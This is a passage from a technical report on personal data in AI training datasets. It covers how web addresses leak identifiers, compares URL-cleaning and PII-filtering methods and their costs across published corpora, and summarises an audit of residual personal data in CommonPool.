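| Domain | `shop.dunmere.example` | Leads to the site | None here, but `tomas-reuter.example` would name its owner |
| Path | `/orders/ilse-varga` | Leads to a page on the site | The customer's name |
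| Query parameter | `item=771` | Selects a product | None |
| Query parameter | `email=ilse%40dunmere.example` | Fills in a form | Her e-mail address |
| Query parameter | `user=48213` | Finds her account | Her user number |
| Query parameter | `session=9f3c` | Keeps her logged in | A temporary key to her account |
| Query parameter | `fbclid=Qx7b` | Lets Meta trace the click that led here | A tracking code |
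| Fragment | `#delivery` | Scrolls to a place on the page | None here, but scripts can put identifiers in it |

In the e-mail address, %40 stands for the @ sign, so a pattern rule that looks for "@" will miss it unless a program decodes the address first. An outsider learns nothing about Ilse from the user number alone. But if the shop adds it to every page she opens, the number links those pages, and one page with her name on it identifies her on all of them. The session token is more dangerous, because anyone who has it may be able to use her account until the token expires.

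A password-reset link can have no parameters, as in `https://shop.dunmere.example/reset/Qz81mV4t`. The last part of the path is the secret, and anyone who opens the link before it expires can choose a new password.

Munir, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *PURL*, loaded pages from 20,000 websites and examined the addresses the pages contacted. Their classifier labelled 196,890 items in these addresses as tracking data. Of these, 93.4% were query parameters, 6.6% were parts of the path and 47 were fragments. Removing query parameters would therefore remove most tracking codes, but it would not remove a customer's name from a path.

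### Why the form of a parameter doesn't show its meaning

Each site has its own parameter names. On YouTube, `v=` selects a video, but another site may use it for the version of a file. `id=` can identify a newspaper article or a patient. `token=` can hold a login, a code that protects a form against forgery, or a marker for the next page of search results. A program cannot determine which of these it has from `token=9f3c` alone.

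Harmless-looking values can also be very sensitive. *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?* (2026), a study of fertility-tracking apps, found that one app sent a Google service the parameter `appmode=ttc`, where `ttc` stands for "trying to conceive". Pattern rules and name detectors would not normally flag this value.

Conversely, the same kind of data appears under many names. West and Aviv reported in *On the Privacy Concerns of URL Query Strings* (2014) that they had found 1.7 million e-mail addresses under more than 2,000 parameter names. The values can also be ambiguous. A pair of coordinates may give the user's location or only centre a map on a landmark.

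Advertising and analytics codes are an exception, because one company defines each code for many sites. *SoK* (2025), a survey of web tracking, traces the practice to the `utm` parameters that Google Analytics introduced in 2005 and Google's click identifier of 2010. Meta and Microsoft later added their own. A list of such codes works on any site, so browsers can remove them automatically.

Some parameters are necessary to reach the page. On many blogs, `?p=812` selects an article, and the address without it leads to the home page. West and Aviv therefore consider both whether a parameter is sensitive and whether the page needs it. In their example, a program can safely remove `zipcode=12345` if it only changes a weather box in the margin, but removing it breaks the link if the whole page is a weather report for that place.

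One prototype tested whether each parameter in a web address was necessary by loading the page with and without it and comparing the results, either as images or by their HTML tags. It tried every combination of parameters, which means 2⁵ = 32 versions of an address with five parameters, so this approach would be far too slow for a web-scale dataset. Opening a link can also have side effects, such as cancelling a subscription.

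### How often addresses expose people

West and Aviv analysed 892 million addresses that people had submitted to a link-handling service, mostly to post them on social platforms. About 55% had at least one parameter. Among the most common parameter names, those for locations had 6.0 million values, those for usernames, e-mail addresses and other account details had 2.1 million, and those for passwords had 0.7 million. Sites had almost always encrypted the passwords, but the researchers found several dozen complete logins in plain text in a shallow search. The counts include values that don't relate to any particular person, because the researchers checked only that most values under each name had the expected format.

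Ramadan, Mannan and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Spill*, looked for links that open something private. They collected 6,094,475 addresses from web archives, paste sites and security services that publish the links they scan. Their program flagged 12,331 as potential exposures, including 26 live password-reset links and 83 access keys for online services. They checked about 30 flagged addresses in each main category by hand and found that 10 to 15% were false alarms. The samples are small, so the true rate could be as high as 30% in some categories. The collection is also not representative of the web as a whole, because the researchers chose many of the addresses by searching for risky domains and keywords.

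Some web addresses leak private information, while others are merely sensitive. A link to an invoice with a working access token exposes a private document, whereas `example.org/cancer-support/` concerns health but opens a public page. A dataset builder has to consider both kinds if the addresses come from people's browsing, because a record of a visit to a cancer support page is harmless only until something connects it to the visitor.

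Neither study examined a training dataset, so the share of addresses in such datasets that expose someone is unknown.

### Four ways to clean the parameters

A builder can remove all parameters, keep only those on an allow-list, remove those on a block-list, or let a model judge each one. The table shows which parameters each method would probably leave in Ilse's address.

| Method | Parameters left | Main loss |
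|---|---|---|
| Remove all | None | Links that need a parameter stop working |
| Allow-list | `item` | Links on sites that nobody has reviewed stop working |
| Block-list used by a browser | `item`, `email`, `user`, `session` | Identifiers that are not on the list stay in |
| Model judgement | `item`, if the model is right | Errors in both directions, and computing time |

All four leave `/orders/ilse-varga` in place, because none of them touches the path.

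Removing everything after the question mark in an address suits a dataset that stores the page text and keeps the address only as a record of its source. It would damage a dataset like CommonPool, whose users need working image addresses. It can also give different pages the same address. If a blog numbers its articles `?p=1`, `?p=2` and so on, a program that removes duplicate addresses will keep only one of them.

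An allow-list favors privacy because it removes any parameter that nobody has approved. But reviewing every parameter name would take a lot of work. West and Aviv counted about 909,000 different names and inspected 861 by hand. An approved parameter can also contain personal data. A search page needs its search terms, for example, but they can include a person's name, as in `q=ilse+varga+hospital`.

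Browsers use block-lists of tracking parameters, most of which are short. When Munir and colleagues compared them in 2023, Firefox's list had 23 parameters, Safari's had 24 and Brave's had 59, while the ad blocker AdGuard's had more than 1,000. Together, the lists they tested had 100% precision but only 10% recall on tracking data. The precision figure is partly circular, because the researchers used several of the same lists to decide which items counted as tracking.

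A block-list made for advertising codes will also miss other identifiers. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested how AI search services handle five parameters when they fetch a page for a user. Anthropic's fetcher removed three, including `fbclid`, but kept `uid` and `mc_eid`, a code that the mailing service Mailchimp uses to identify newsletter recipients. OpenAI's and xAI's fetchers kept all five. All three services treated an address without its parameters as a different page, which is a sensible default when only the site knows what the parameters do.

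Munir and colleagues' own classifier did much better than the lists, with a precision of 93.4% and a recall of 99.9% on query parameters. It ignores parameter names and uses a record of how the page runs, such as whether a script copied a cookie into the address. Removing what it flagged caused problems on 3 of 50 websites. A dataset builder could hardly use it on stored addresses, though, because it has to load each page in a browser. And because it looks for data sent to outside trackers, it would not examine a shop's own use of `email=`.

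A language model can judge an address without loading the page. It would probably recognise `email=` and `session=`, but it has no more evidence about `v=` or `id=` than a person reading the same address. Comparing many addresses from one site would help. West and Aviv measured how much each parameter's values vary, on a scale up to 1. `user` scored 0.53 and `email` 0.49, while a parameter such as `gender`, which has few possible values, scores low. They used this measure to find other sensitive parameters that were too rare for their manual check.

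### Privacy Filter on web addresses

OpenAI's Privacy Filter has a category for web addresses and IP addresses that are meant for a private audience or identify a private person. This category had the lowest precision of the eight on the short English examples that de Bourcy and colleagues wrote to test the effect of context.

| Clue to the category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.835 |
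| Before the address | 0.855 | 0.942 |
| After the address | 0.730 | 0.872 |

In examples without a clue, the filter was wrong about nearly four in ten of the items it marked as private addresses. It probably mistook other kinds of personal data for web addresses, since every example contained a personal detail. If so, the test doesn't show how often the filter masks an ordinary public link. OpenAI's main test, PII-Masking-300k, doesn't show this either, because it counts only IP addresses in this category.

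Line breaks can make the filter miss a link and mark fragments of it as names. When de Bourcy and colleagues split up a LinkedIn address, the filter still protected the person, because the two fragments it marked were the person's name. A user number at the end of a link would not be protected this way, because once a line break separates `48213` from the rest of the address, it looks like any other number.

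### A worked example: PhreshPhish

*PhreshPhish* contains about 367,000 legitimate and 250,000 phishing pages, each with its address and HTML code. Some of the legitimate addresses came from Google searches for well-known brands. Others came from the browsing records of more than six million users of Webroot, a security product of OpenText, where the dataset's makers work. They chose browsing records because these reflect what people actually visit better than a web crawl does. The records can therefore include pages that a crawler would never find, such as a customer's order page, because no public page links to them. The makers describe the records as anonymised, but an address like Ilse's contains her name even if the record has no other identifying details.

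They clean only the legitimate pages, in five steps:

1. A program removes all query parameters from the address.
2. It replaces special characters such as "/" and "-" with spaces, so that Ilse's address becomes roughly "shop dunmere example orders ilse varga".
3. A named-entity recognition model looks for people's names in these words.
4. If it finds one, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a small open language model, judges whether the name belongs to a public figure.
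5. If the model decides that it does not, the program drops the address and the whole page.

Dropping the page protects people well when the earlier steps work, because it also removes any phone number or home address on it. But the check covers only the web address, so if the shop used `/orders/7731` and put "Thank you, Ilse Varga" at the top of the page, the name would stay in the dataset.

### Lower-case names

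The third step has a likely weakness. The paper describes the name detector as a DistilBERT model, but its footnote links to a different model. In *bert-base-NER*, the developer dslim describes the linked model as a version of bert-base-cased trained on Reuters news stories. A cased model treats "Varga" and "varga" as different words. dslim also offers a DistilBERT version, so the makers may have used either.

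News stories capitalise names, but most sites write their paths in lower case. The cleaning process keeps the original capitalisation, which only helps if the site used capitals. Two 2019 papers, *ner and pos when nothing is capitalized* (Mayhew, Tsygankova and Roth) and *Robustness to Capitalization Errors in Named Entity Recognition* (Bodapati, Yun and Al-Onaizan), measured how well models trained on news perform on text without capitals. Both used the same collection of Reuters stories that dslim used. The table gives F1 for all kinds of names together.

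| Study and model | Normal text | Lower-case text | Lower-case text, after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhew and colleagues, ELMo | 0.925 | 0.345 | 0.893 |
| Bodapati and colleagues, ELMo | 0.920 | 0.348 | 0.887 |
| Bodapati and colleagues, BiLSTM | 0.908 | 0.004 | 0.853 |
| Bodapati and colleagues, linear model | 0.892 | 0.578 | 0.856 |

The models that Bodapati and colleagues trained only on normal text scored at most 0.12 on lower-case text in Spanish, Dutch and German. These models are older than BERT, so the drop for dslim's model may be smaller. It could also be larger on addresses, which have no sentence around the name to help identify it.

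The table also shows the remedy: training on a mixture of normal and lower-case text, which barely reduces performance on normal text. Restoring the capitals with a separate program works less well. When Mayhew and colleagues tried this with a model trained on normal text, F1 was 0.829, and the program sometimes failed to capitalise names, as in "Mr. susulu". A builder could also choose a model that ignores capitals.

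### What each error does to the person

*PhreshPhish* gives no error rates for any of its steps. The possible errors follow from how the steps work.

| Step | Possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove parameters | The identifier is in the path | A reset token or user number stays in the address |
| Turn into words | The name runs together, as in `ilsevarga` | The name detector gets one unfamiliar word and may miss it |
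| Find names | The model misses "ilse varga" | Her name and the page stay in the dataset |
| Find names | The model takes the "ingrid" in `/chairs/ingrid` for a person | The dataset may lose a page about furniture |
| Judge fame | The model confuses a private Tomas Reuter with the singer | His name and the page stay |
| Judge fame | The model doesn't know the mayor, Edda Lind | The dataset loses a page about her public work |

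Name detectors may miss names with accented letters more often than other names. Web addresses often encode these letters, so "Jürgen" becomes `J%C3%BCrgen`. If the program replaces the percent signs with spaces before decoding the address, the detector receives "J C3 BCrgen".

The program drops a page only if the name detector finds a name in the address and SmolLM2 then judges that it doesn't belong to a public figure. For example, if 1,000 addresses contain a private customer's name, the detector finds 600 of them, and SmolLM2 wrongly takes 60 of those for public figures, the program drops 540 pages and leaves 460, a recall of 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. The fame check can keep pages about public figures in the dataset, but it can't catch private names that the detector missed.

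The dataset's makers could measure these errors by having someone read a random sample of the addresses that remain in the dataset. Addresses are much shorter than whole web pages, so it is practical to read thousands of them.

### E-mail addresses, phone numbers and logins

*PhreshPhish* leaves contact details in its legitimate pages because private ones are hard to tell from customer support details. That reason is weaker for web addresses. Removing URL parameters already takes out `email=` values, but it leaves the email address in a link such as `/unsubscribe/ilse@dunmere.example`. A company has little reason to put its own support address in such a link, so a simple pattern rule could drop these pages with little loss.

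The makers skipped the phishing pages partly because fake contact details can help a detector recognise fraud. But phishing links can also contain the target's real e-mail address, which lets the fake login form fill itself in. The victims of these attacks could have less protection in the dataset than the customers of legitimate shops. The different treatment can also distort fraud detection, because if only phishing addresses have query parameters, a model trained on the data may learn to treat a question mark as a sign of fraud.

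The second assumption is that sites keep sensitive data behind logins, so a scraper that doesn't log in won't collect it. This holds for most accounts, but a link containing a token can open a private page without a login. *The Tragedy of Convenience* tested links that companies had sent by text message and found 701 that showed personal information, such as financial details or national ID numbers, to anyone who opened them. Of the 177 services these links belonged to, 172 required only the token in the link, and the other five put the personal data in the address itself or in one it redirected to. All 701 links still worked more than a year after the message was sent, and 46% worked after at least two years.

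These links were a small share of the 322,949 the researchers collected, and text messages probably contain more private links than ordinary browsing does. But browsing records include the pages people open from such messages. A scraper that visits those pages soon afterwards would also find links that expire within days, which the study deliberately excluded.

The order of the steps matters, but the description of the pipeline doesn't give it. If the scraper opened each page at its full address before the program removed the parameters, the dataset would keep the private page and lose only the token that opened it. If the program removed the parameters first, most such links would fail, but links with a token in the path would still work.

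## Filtering billions of documents

A filter that takes a hundredth of a second per page would need more than three years to process ten billion pages on one processor core. Dataset builders therefore often choose a detector for its speed, even when they know a slower one would find more personal data.

### What each detector costs

Yashwant and colleagues timed four redaction tools on 100 synthetic résumés averaging 523 characters. They ran each tool in a single process on a workstation, without a graphics processor (GPU). Three of the tools find names with a spaCy model. The last column of the table multiplies the median time by 184 million, the number of texts in the Japanese web corpus that Minamoto and colleagues want to filter.

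| Tool | Median time per résumé | 184 million texts, one process |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules only | 0.20 ms | 10 hours |
| Pattern rules and spaCy's name detector | 13.48 ms | 29 days |
| Pattern rules and Presidio, for names only | 30.23 ms | 64 days |
| Presidio with a few extra rules | 37.59 ms | 80 days |

The rules missed every referee's name in the résumés, while the three slower tools found them all. Calling spaCy's name detector directly takes about a third as long as using Presidio, because the program can switch off the grammatical analysis that spaCy runs by default.

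These totals are probably too low for real web pages. The Japanese texts average 2,474 characters, nearly five times the length of the résumés. Yashwant and colleagues expect spaCy's running time to grow roughly in line with length. If so, Presidio would need about 380 days and the rules about two days.

But a builder can split the work among many processors. Elazar and colleagues analysed their ten datasets on a machine with 224 processors. With one process on each, Presidio would get through the 184 million texts in under two days, so running time alone need not rule it out for a corpus of this size.

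The web pages in Dolma 3, the training data for the language model Olmo 3, contain 36.5 terabytes of text. At the speeds in the table, the 224 processors would take 17 hours to run the rules on this text and about four and a half months to run Presidio.

Neural token classifiers need even more computation. Sadani and Kumar ran OpenAI's Privacy Filter without a GPU at about one second per 512 tokens. At that speed, processing Dolma 3's eight trillion tokens of web text would take roughly 500 years. GPUs are much faster, but developers also need them for training. Minamoto and colleagues estimate that ModernBERT, a fairly small classifier, would take more than a month on eight GPUs to read their 184 million texts.

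### Filtering after the other cleaning steps

Dataset builders can avoid checking most documents for personal data by first removing low-quality pages and duplicates. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the Dolma 3 pipeline started with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple quality rules reduced them to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, so a personal-data filter that runs after these steps has to read only one document in 26.

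The order also affects deduplication. If a program first replaces every phone number with a random one, two copies of the same page no longer match exactly, and both may stay in the dataset. Masking can instead make different pages identical. Elazar and colleagues found many pages in C4 from a reverse phone lookup site, all generated from one template and each with a different number. If a filter masks the numbers first, deduplication may delete all but one of these pages.

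### What builders of published corpora do

*Dolma* (2024) describes Presidio as impractical for three trillion tokens. It instead uses pattern rules, which can find e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with high precision. If a web page has five or fewer matches, the program masks them, and if it has more, the program drops the page. Reddit posts are short, so the program drops any post with a match. In code, it also looks for passwords and keys and drops every file that contains one.

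Dolma's rules masked personal data in only 0.02% of web documents and removed another 0.001% of documents. But Elazar and colleagues' estimates for C4, another collection drawn from Common Crawl, imply a total of nearly eight real e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses per hundred documents. Even if each affected page contained five of these, about 1.5% of pages would need changing, more than 70 times the share Dolma changed. Differences between the two collections can hardly explain such a large gap, so Dolma's rules probably left many of these details in place.

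Dolma 3's builders used language models only on a collection of academic PDFs. They had noticed that the same details can be harmless in one document and private in another. A conference paper publishes its authors' names and employers, whereas a bank statement may give the same facts about a customer. Their rule depends on whether a document of that type is meant for the public.

Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, reads the first page of each PDF and checks whether it contains sensitive items, such as government ID numbers, or links medical, employment or similar details to a particular person. The smaller Gemma 3 4B reads the first 5,000 characters and identifies the type of document. A set of rules then combines the answers and drops the documents that should not be public. This removed 4.9% of 156 million PDFs. Because the larger model reads only the first page, the filter would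 probably miss a list of patients in an appendix.

Web pages make up 76% of the tokens in the final Dolma 3 mix, and PDFs about 14%. In its main account of the web pages, *Olmo 3* describes text extraction, quality rules, deduplication and sorting by topic, but does not mention a step for personal data.

The Common Corpus team used Presidio on two trillion tokens, not much less than the amount for which Dolma's team ruled it out. *Common Corpus* (2025) lists phone numbers, e-mail addresses, IBANs, IP addresses and web addresses, all of which pattern rules can find, so the team may not have needed Presidio's slow name detector. With its standard settings, Presidio recognised only 55–60% of the texts that contained phone numbers, because number formats vary so much. Custom patterns raised this to 85%.

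Several smaller projects also look only for items with a fixed format:

- *The German Commons* (2025) presents 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German text, which its builders filtered with pattern rules and Presidio.
- *From Data to Device* (2026) describes ELMOD, a German and English model for phones, whose developers ran pattern rules on all its training data, including code.
- *KLUE* (2021), a set of Korean language tests, comes with models trained on text in which the builders had replaced 16 kinds of personal data, all detectable with pattern rules.

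FineWeb, Hugging Face's web corpus of 15 trillion tokens, has an even narrower filter. According to its dataset card, pattern-matching rules replace e-mail addresses and public IP addresses. The builders chose not to filter phone numbers because the rules for finding them raised too many false alarms.

| Corpus | Detector | Items | After a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dolma* | Pattern rules | E-mail, phone, IP address; secrets in code | Masks up to five items, drops pages with more |
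| Dolma 3, PDFs only (*Olmo 3*) | Two language models, then rules | Sensitive details, judged by type of document | Drops the document |
| *Common Corpus* | Presidio and custom patterns | E-mail, phone, IBAN, IP address, web address | Puts in realistic invented values |
| *The German Commons* | Pattern rules and Presidio | E-mail, phone, IBAN, card number, IP address, web address | Puts in fixed generic values |
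| ELMOD (*From Data to Device*) | Pattern rules, with Presidio for the replacement | E-mail, phone, IBAN, card number | Masks the item |
| *KLUE* | Pattern rules | 16 kinds of item | Puts in substitutes |
| FineWeb | Pattern rules | E-mail, public IP address | Puts in fixed generic values |

Of these filters, only the PDF filter looks for people's names, the most common kind of personal data. The others don't, partly because of cost and partly because a name filter would also have to distinguish public figures from private people.

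Some developers reveal less about their filters. Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 mentions removing data from websites likely to contain a lot of PII, and Google's model card for Gemma 3 mentions automated techniques for filtering out certain personal information, but neither gives error rates.

*Apertus* (2025) describes a family of models trained on text in 1,811 languages. Its developers removed PII, along with all data from websites whose opt-outs from AI crawling were in force in January 2025. These opt-outs protect people only if the site's owner has acted, and Tomas Reuter cannot opt out on behalf of the newspaper that wrote about him.

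### Cascades

A cascade is a series of detectors run in order from fastest to slowest. A fast one scans every document and passes on those that might contain personal data, and a slower one scans only those. An e-mail filter can work the same way by applying its full pattern only to pages that contain an @ sign.

Minamoto and colleagues used a cascade to collect their examples of sensitive information. They started with 2.61 million Japanese web texts.

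| Stage | Texts left |
|---|---|
| Sample from the web corpus | 2,610,000 |
| A named-entity recognition model finds a person's name | 1,060,000 |
| Two small language models both find sensitive information | 2,373 |
| A large language model, gpt-oss-120b, agrees | 1,216 |

The small models, Swallow (eight billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (nine billion), made more mistakes with a single long prompt, so each answered three separate questions about a text: whether it contained sensitive information, whether a name went with that information, and whether that was the full name of a living person. The large model could handle all three questions in one prompt, which also included an instruction to ignore people who were only connected to the case, such as a patient's doctor.

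Each small model performed poorly on its own. The researchers read 100 of the texts that each had flagged and found a precision of 0.32 for Swallow and 0.11 for Gemma. Keeping only texts that Gemma flagged with at least 0.8 confidence raised its precision to just 0.16. Requiring both models to agree was far more effective, raising precision to 0.55.

Suppose, for illustration, that the name detector takes 13 milliseconds per text, the small models take one second in total, and the large model takes ten seconds. Running the large model on all 2.61 million texts would take 302 days. The cascade takes about 13 days, and the small models account for more than 12 of them. The large model finishes in under seven hours because it reads only one text in 1,100. To make this cascade faster, a builder would have to replace the small models.

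The drawback is that a text rejected at any stage never reaches the later ones. At a precision of 0.11, about 7,900 of the 72,262 texts Gemma flagged contained sensitive information. The 2,373 texts on which both models agreed included only about 1,300 of these, or one in six. The precision figures come from samples of 100 texts, so the true share could be from a tenth to a third. This loss mattered little to Minamoto and colleagues, who wanted a clean set of examples. A builder who used the same cascade to clean a corpus would leave most of the sensitive texts in it.

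### A fast classifier trained on the results

Minamoto and colleagues then used these examples to train classifiers fast enough to run on the full corpus. They kept the 954 texts about medical history, crime and disability, the only categories with enough examples. Two people checked the labels and judged 90% of them correct. The researchers added 8,586 texts in which both small models had found nothing.

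They first tested the classifiers by cross-validation, training on four fifths of the examples, testing on the rest, and repeating this until every example had been in the test set once. Two people then read samples of what each classifier flagged among the 1.06 million texts with names. The last two columns of the table give each reader's results.

| Model | Precision in cross-validation | Sensitive fact about an identifiable person | Only the general topic |
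|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, decision trees using word frequencies | 0.893 | 0.23, 0.22 | 0.65, 0.69 |
| Support vector machine, using document vectors | 0.942 | 0.31, 0.31 | 0.53, 0.55 |
| ModernBERT | above 0.95 | 0.47, 0.45 | 0.47, 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-120b, without training | – | 0.71, 0.69 | 0.19, 0.23 |

The two faster classifiers dropped even further than ModernBERT. For all three, the last two columns add up to a figure close to the cross-validation precision, so they too had mostly learned to recognize the topic. Even the large model was wrong about three times in ten.

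Precision might be somewhat higher on a fresh corpus than in the hand check. To keep the test fair, Minamoto and colleagues left out the texts they had used for training, which included many of the clearest cases, those that three language models had agreed on.

The faster models are less accurate. LightGBM could process all 184 million texts in less than a day on eight CPU cores, while ModernBERT would need more than a month on eight GPUs. Minamoto and colleagues therefore suggest another cascade, in which a fast classifier picks out texts on sensitive topics and a stronger model determines whether each one is about an identifiable person. They have not yet tested this.

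A first stage like this needs high recall above all, because the next model can correct false alarms but not misses. Minamoto and colleagues measured recall of up to 0.91 for two classifiers combined, but only on the kinds of text that their language models had already found. Sensitive text that those models tend to overlook would not be counted as a miss.

### Deleting, masking, substituting or dropping the page

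A builder also has to decide what to replace each match with. The choice affects how the text reads and how easily someone can later spot the filter's mistakes. The table shows what each method does to "Ring Tomas on 020 7946 0123".

| Method | Resulting text | If the filter missed an item | If the filter removed a harmless string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the item | "Ring on" | The item is easy to find by searching | The gap is hard to notice |
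| Mask it | "Ring PERSON on PHONE_NUMBER" | The item is easy to find by searching | The placeholder may look out of place, as in "ISBN PHONE_NUMBER" |
| Substitute a realistic value | "Ring Jonas on 020 7946 0588" | The item is hidden among the invented ones | A false ISBN or part number looks real |
| Drop the page | None | The page stays, with everything on it | The whole page is missing |

Deletion damages the text most. *PrivacyMind* (2023), a study of how to adapt language models to private data, notes that deletion can remove a sentence's subject or object, and that a model trained on such sentences may learn to write incoherently. Placeholders keep the sentence structure, and numbered placeholders can also show which mentions refer to the same person. The tools that Yashwant and colleagues tested replace every occurrence of the same full name with the same placeholder, such as PERSON_1,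 but give the first name alone a different number.

The choice of replacement doesn't affect what the detector finds. Sadani and Kumar used Privacy Filter to find personal strings, then compared replacing them with placeholders, random substitutes and substitutes written by a small language model. All three methods left the same share of personal strings in the text, about a quarter.

Masking and substitution differ in how easily a reader can spot the personal data a filter misses. In a masked document, any name or number left was in the original, so anyone searching for personal data can pick it out. If the filter inserts realistic substitutes instead, only about one in four of the names and numbers is real, and a reader cannot tell which. Researchers who remove names from medical records call this "hiding in plain sight".

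Replacing personal data with invented values also makes it harder to find the data that the filter missed. An auditor can search a masked dataset for anything that still looks like a phone number, but in a dataset full of invented numbers, the same search returns mostly fakes. *The German Commons* publishes its replacement strings so that users can find them and swap them for something else, but the list also lets anyone pick out the real strings that remain.

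Even without a list, anyone who counts the names can spot the substitutes if they repeat too often. In 160 English documents that mentioned people 274 times, the small language model used only ten different names, mostly copied from the examples in its prompt, while a random generator used 31. Without a GPU, the model also took about 41 seconds per document, compared with less than two seconds for the random generator, including detection.

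An invented value may also belong to a real person. FineWeb's builders chose replacement IP addresses that did not respond when tested, and regulators in some countries reserve phone numbers for use in fiction, but no names are reserved this way. If a filter changes "Tomas Reuter" to "Jonas Keller" in a sentence about a psychiatric ward, a real Jonas Keller may appear to have been a patient.

Dropping the whole page gives the most protection when personal items come in groups. If a staff page has six e-mail addresses and a detector finds each with a probability of 0.8, masking leaves an average of 1.2 addresses on the page. A rule that drops any page with a match would keep this page only if the detector missed all six addresses, a chance of about 1 in 15,600. Dolma's rule of dropping pages with more than five matches would remove it only if the detector found all six, a chance of 26%. Both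 probabilities assume that the misses are independent, but a detector that can't read one "[at]" address on a page will probably miss the others too.

Dropping pages also removes a lot of harmless text if personal data is common. Names appeared in 41% of the Japanese web texts, so dropping every page with a name would remove two fifths of the corpus.

### Effects on the trained model

Dataset builders worry that filtering will make a model worse. *KLUE* reports a trade-off between removing personal data and model performance, so its builders replaced only items that pattern rules can find.

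Dolma's builders trained test models on versions of the data that differed in how PII was handled, such as by masking or removing it, and found no difference in performance. They had expected this because the filter changed so few documents. The result suggests that filtering only contact details is unlikely to hurt performance, but it does not show how masking every private name would affect a model.

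Sadani and Kumar found that replacing personal data had a very large effect on a narrower task, training a small model to find such data. They trained the model on synthetic English documents, either original or with the personal items replaced, and tested it on original documents. They took the positions of the items from the dataset's own records, so detection errors did not affect the results. The table gives F1 for two sizes of training set.

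| Training text | 400 documents | 160 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.908 |
| Random substitutes | 0.656 | 0.506 |
| Substitutes from a language model | – | 0.346 |
| Placeholders | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The model trained on placeholders learned to find placeholders and recognised no real names or numbers. A masked corpus is therefore useless for training the next PII filter to find the kinds of data that were masked. Masking should affect a general language model much less, since most of its training text contains no placeholders. The language model's substitutes sounded more natural than the random ones but worked less well, probably because they had so little variety.

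The builders of Common Corpus chose realistic values because they feared that placeholders would make a model worse at handling real phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Their two models, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, performed about as well as others of similar size. But those models also differ in their training text and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the substitutes. Models fine-tuned on Presidio-masked text left placeholders in their answers, which supports the concern.

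## What remains in a dataset after filtering

Even a filter that rarely misses anything leaves a lot of personal data in a very large dataset. Subramani, Ghate and Diab hand-checked a sample of detections and estimated that the Pile holds 12.6 million real e-mail addresses. A filter with a recall of 98% would leave about 250,000 of them. To leave fewer than 1,000, it would need a recall above 99.99%.

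Personal details that appear on several pages are more likely to remain after filtering. If an e-mail address is on ten pages and the filter catches each copy with a probability of 0.98, the chance that at least one copy remains is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, if the misses are independent. The chance is lower if the misses tend to occur together.

Builders rarely know their filter's recall on real web data, so the surest way to learn what personal data remains is to search the finished dataset and inspect the results. Hong and colleagues did this for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. The figures below come from the newest version of their paper, and some differ from earlier versions.

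### How the audit worked

In April 2025, the researchers downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, a random 0.1% sample containing 12.8 million image links with captions. They kept the download tool's default settings, which included face blurring. About 21% of the links no longer worked, leaving roughly 10 million images.

A text-recognition program extracted any writing in the images, and Presidio searched this text and the captions. It reported names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, but many of its reports were wrong. For example, it labeled random strings of digits as identity or bank account numbers. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find candidates, and they counted a document only after a person had looked at it.

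The counts are minimums because the searches covered mainly English and nobody checked the documents that the searches did not pick out. The researchers scaled some counts up to the full dataset with a 95% confidence interval, which accounts for chance in drawing the sample but not for anything the searches missed.

| What they looked for | Confirmed | Estimate for all of CommonPool |
|---|---|---|
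| Résumés of people they could also find online | 168 in 12.8 million samples | 136,000 to 200,000 |
| Images with a human face where the blurring tool found none | 854 in 100,000 images | 100 to 119 million |
| A full name with a religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation | 142 in 12.8 million samples | None given |
| Identity documents and payment cards | Several kinds, not counted | None given |

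### Résumés and identity documents

A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" led to 3,634 downloadable images. Of these, 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. To check that the people existed, the researchers looked for a LinkedIn profile, news report or similar page with the same name and at least three matching details, such as a job title or a graduation year. They found one for 168 documents. Scaling up from all 805 would give about 800,000 résumés, but some of those may describe invented people.

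Most of the 168 résumés gave contact details. Some also gave a birth date, marital status, religion, disability or criminal record. A few exposed other people, such as referees and the writer's children. Most of the images came from image-hosting sites, and 20 of the résumés appeared on more than one.

The researchers also found credit cards, driving licences, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates. Some card images showed the holder's full name and the security code. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some US states publish such documents anyway.

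### Faces

CommonPool's curators used a detector called SCRFD to find the faces that the download tool blurs. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it detected a face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and found human faces in 854 and drawings in 357. The other 234 were false alarms.

Those 854 images are less than 1% of the 100,000 in the sample, but at that rate the full dataset would contain more than 100 million such images. The true number is higher, because both detectors can miss the same face and because the count leaves out images in which SCRFD found one face but missed another.

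Most of the faces that blurring missed covered fewer than 400 pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise on their own. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 155 with a location, and 48 showed a child. If the share of children is the same across the whole dataset, about six million images show a child's unblurred face.

### Locations and sensitive facts

Photo files contain Exif tags, hidden fields where a camera or editing program stores details such as the time, place and owner's name. CommonPool's download tool copies these tags into the dataset. In the sample, about 102,000 images had a location tag. Hong and colleagues checked 5,000 of these and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. About 6% of the images with exact coordinates also had a full name in their tags.

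Hong and colleagues give no totals for the whole dataset, but these shares would mean roughly 29 million images with exact coordinates, including 1.7 million with a name. Not all of these images expose someone's home. For example, a professional photographer's name may appear with the coordinates of a cathedral.

The 142 images that tied a full name to a sensitive fact include 81 about race or ethnicity, 42 about religion and 22 about sexual orientation, with some overlap. Many concern celebrities or religious leaders, whose background is common knowledge. Others come from news articles, and the people in them had probably agreed to the disclosure. One caption names a high school student at a queer event, in a photo that the student had given to a news site for an interview. Hong and colleagues altered the details of their examples to protect the people in them. The search considered only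 two-word names, so it missed many people with longer names.

### Weak detector or no filter

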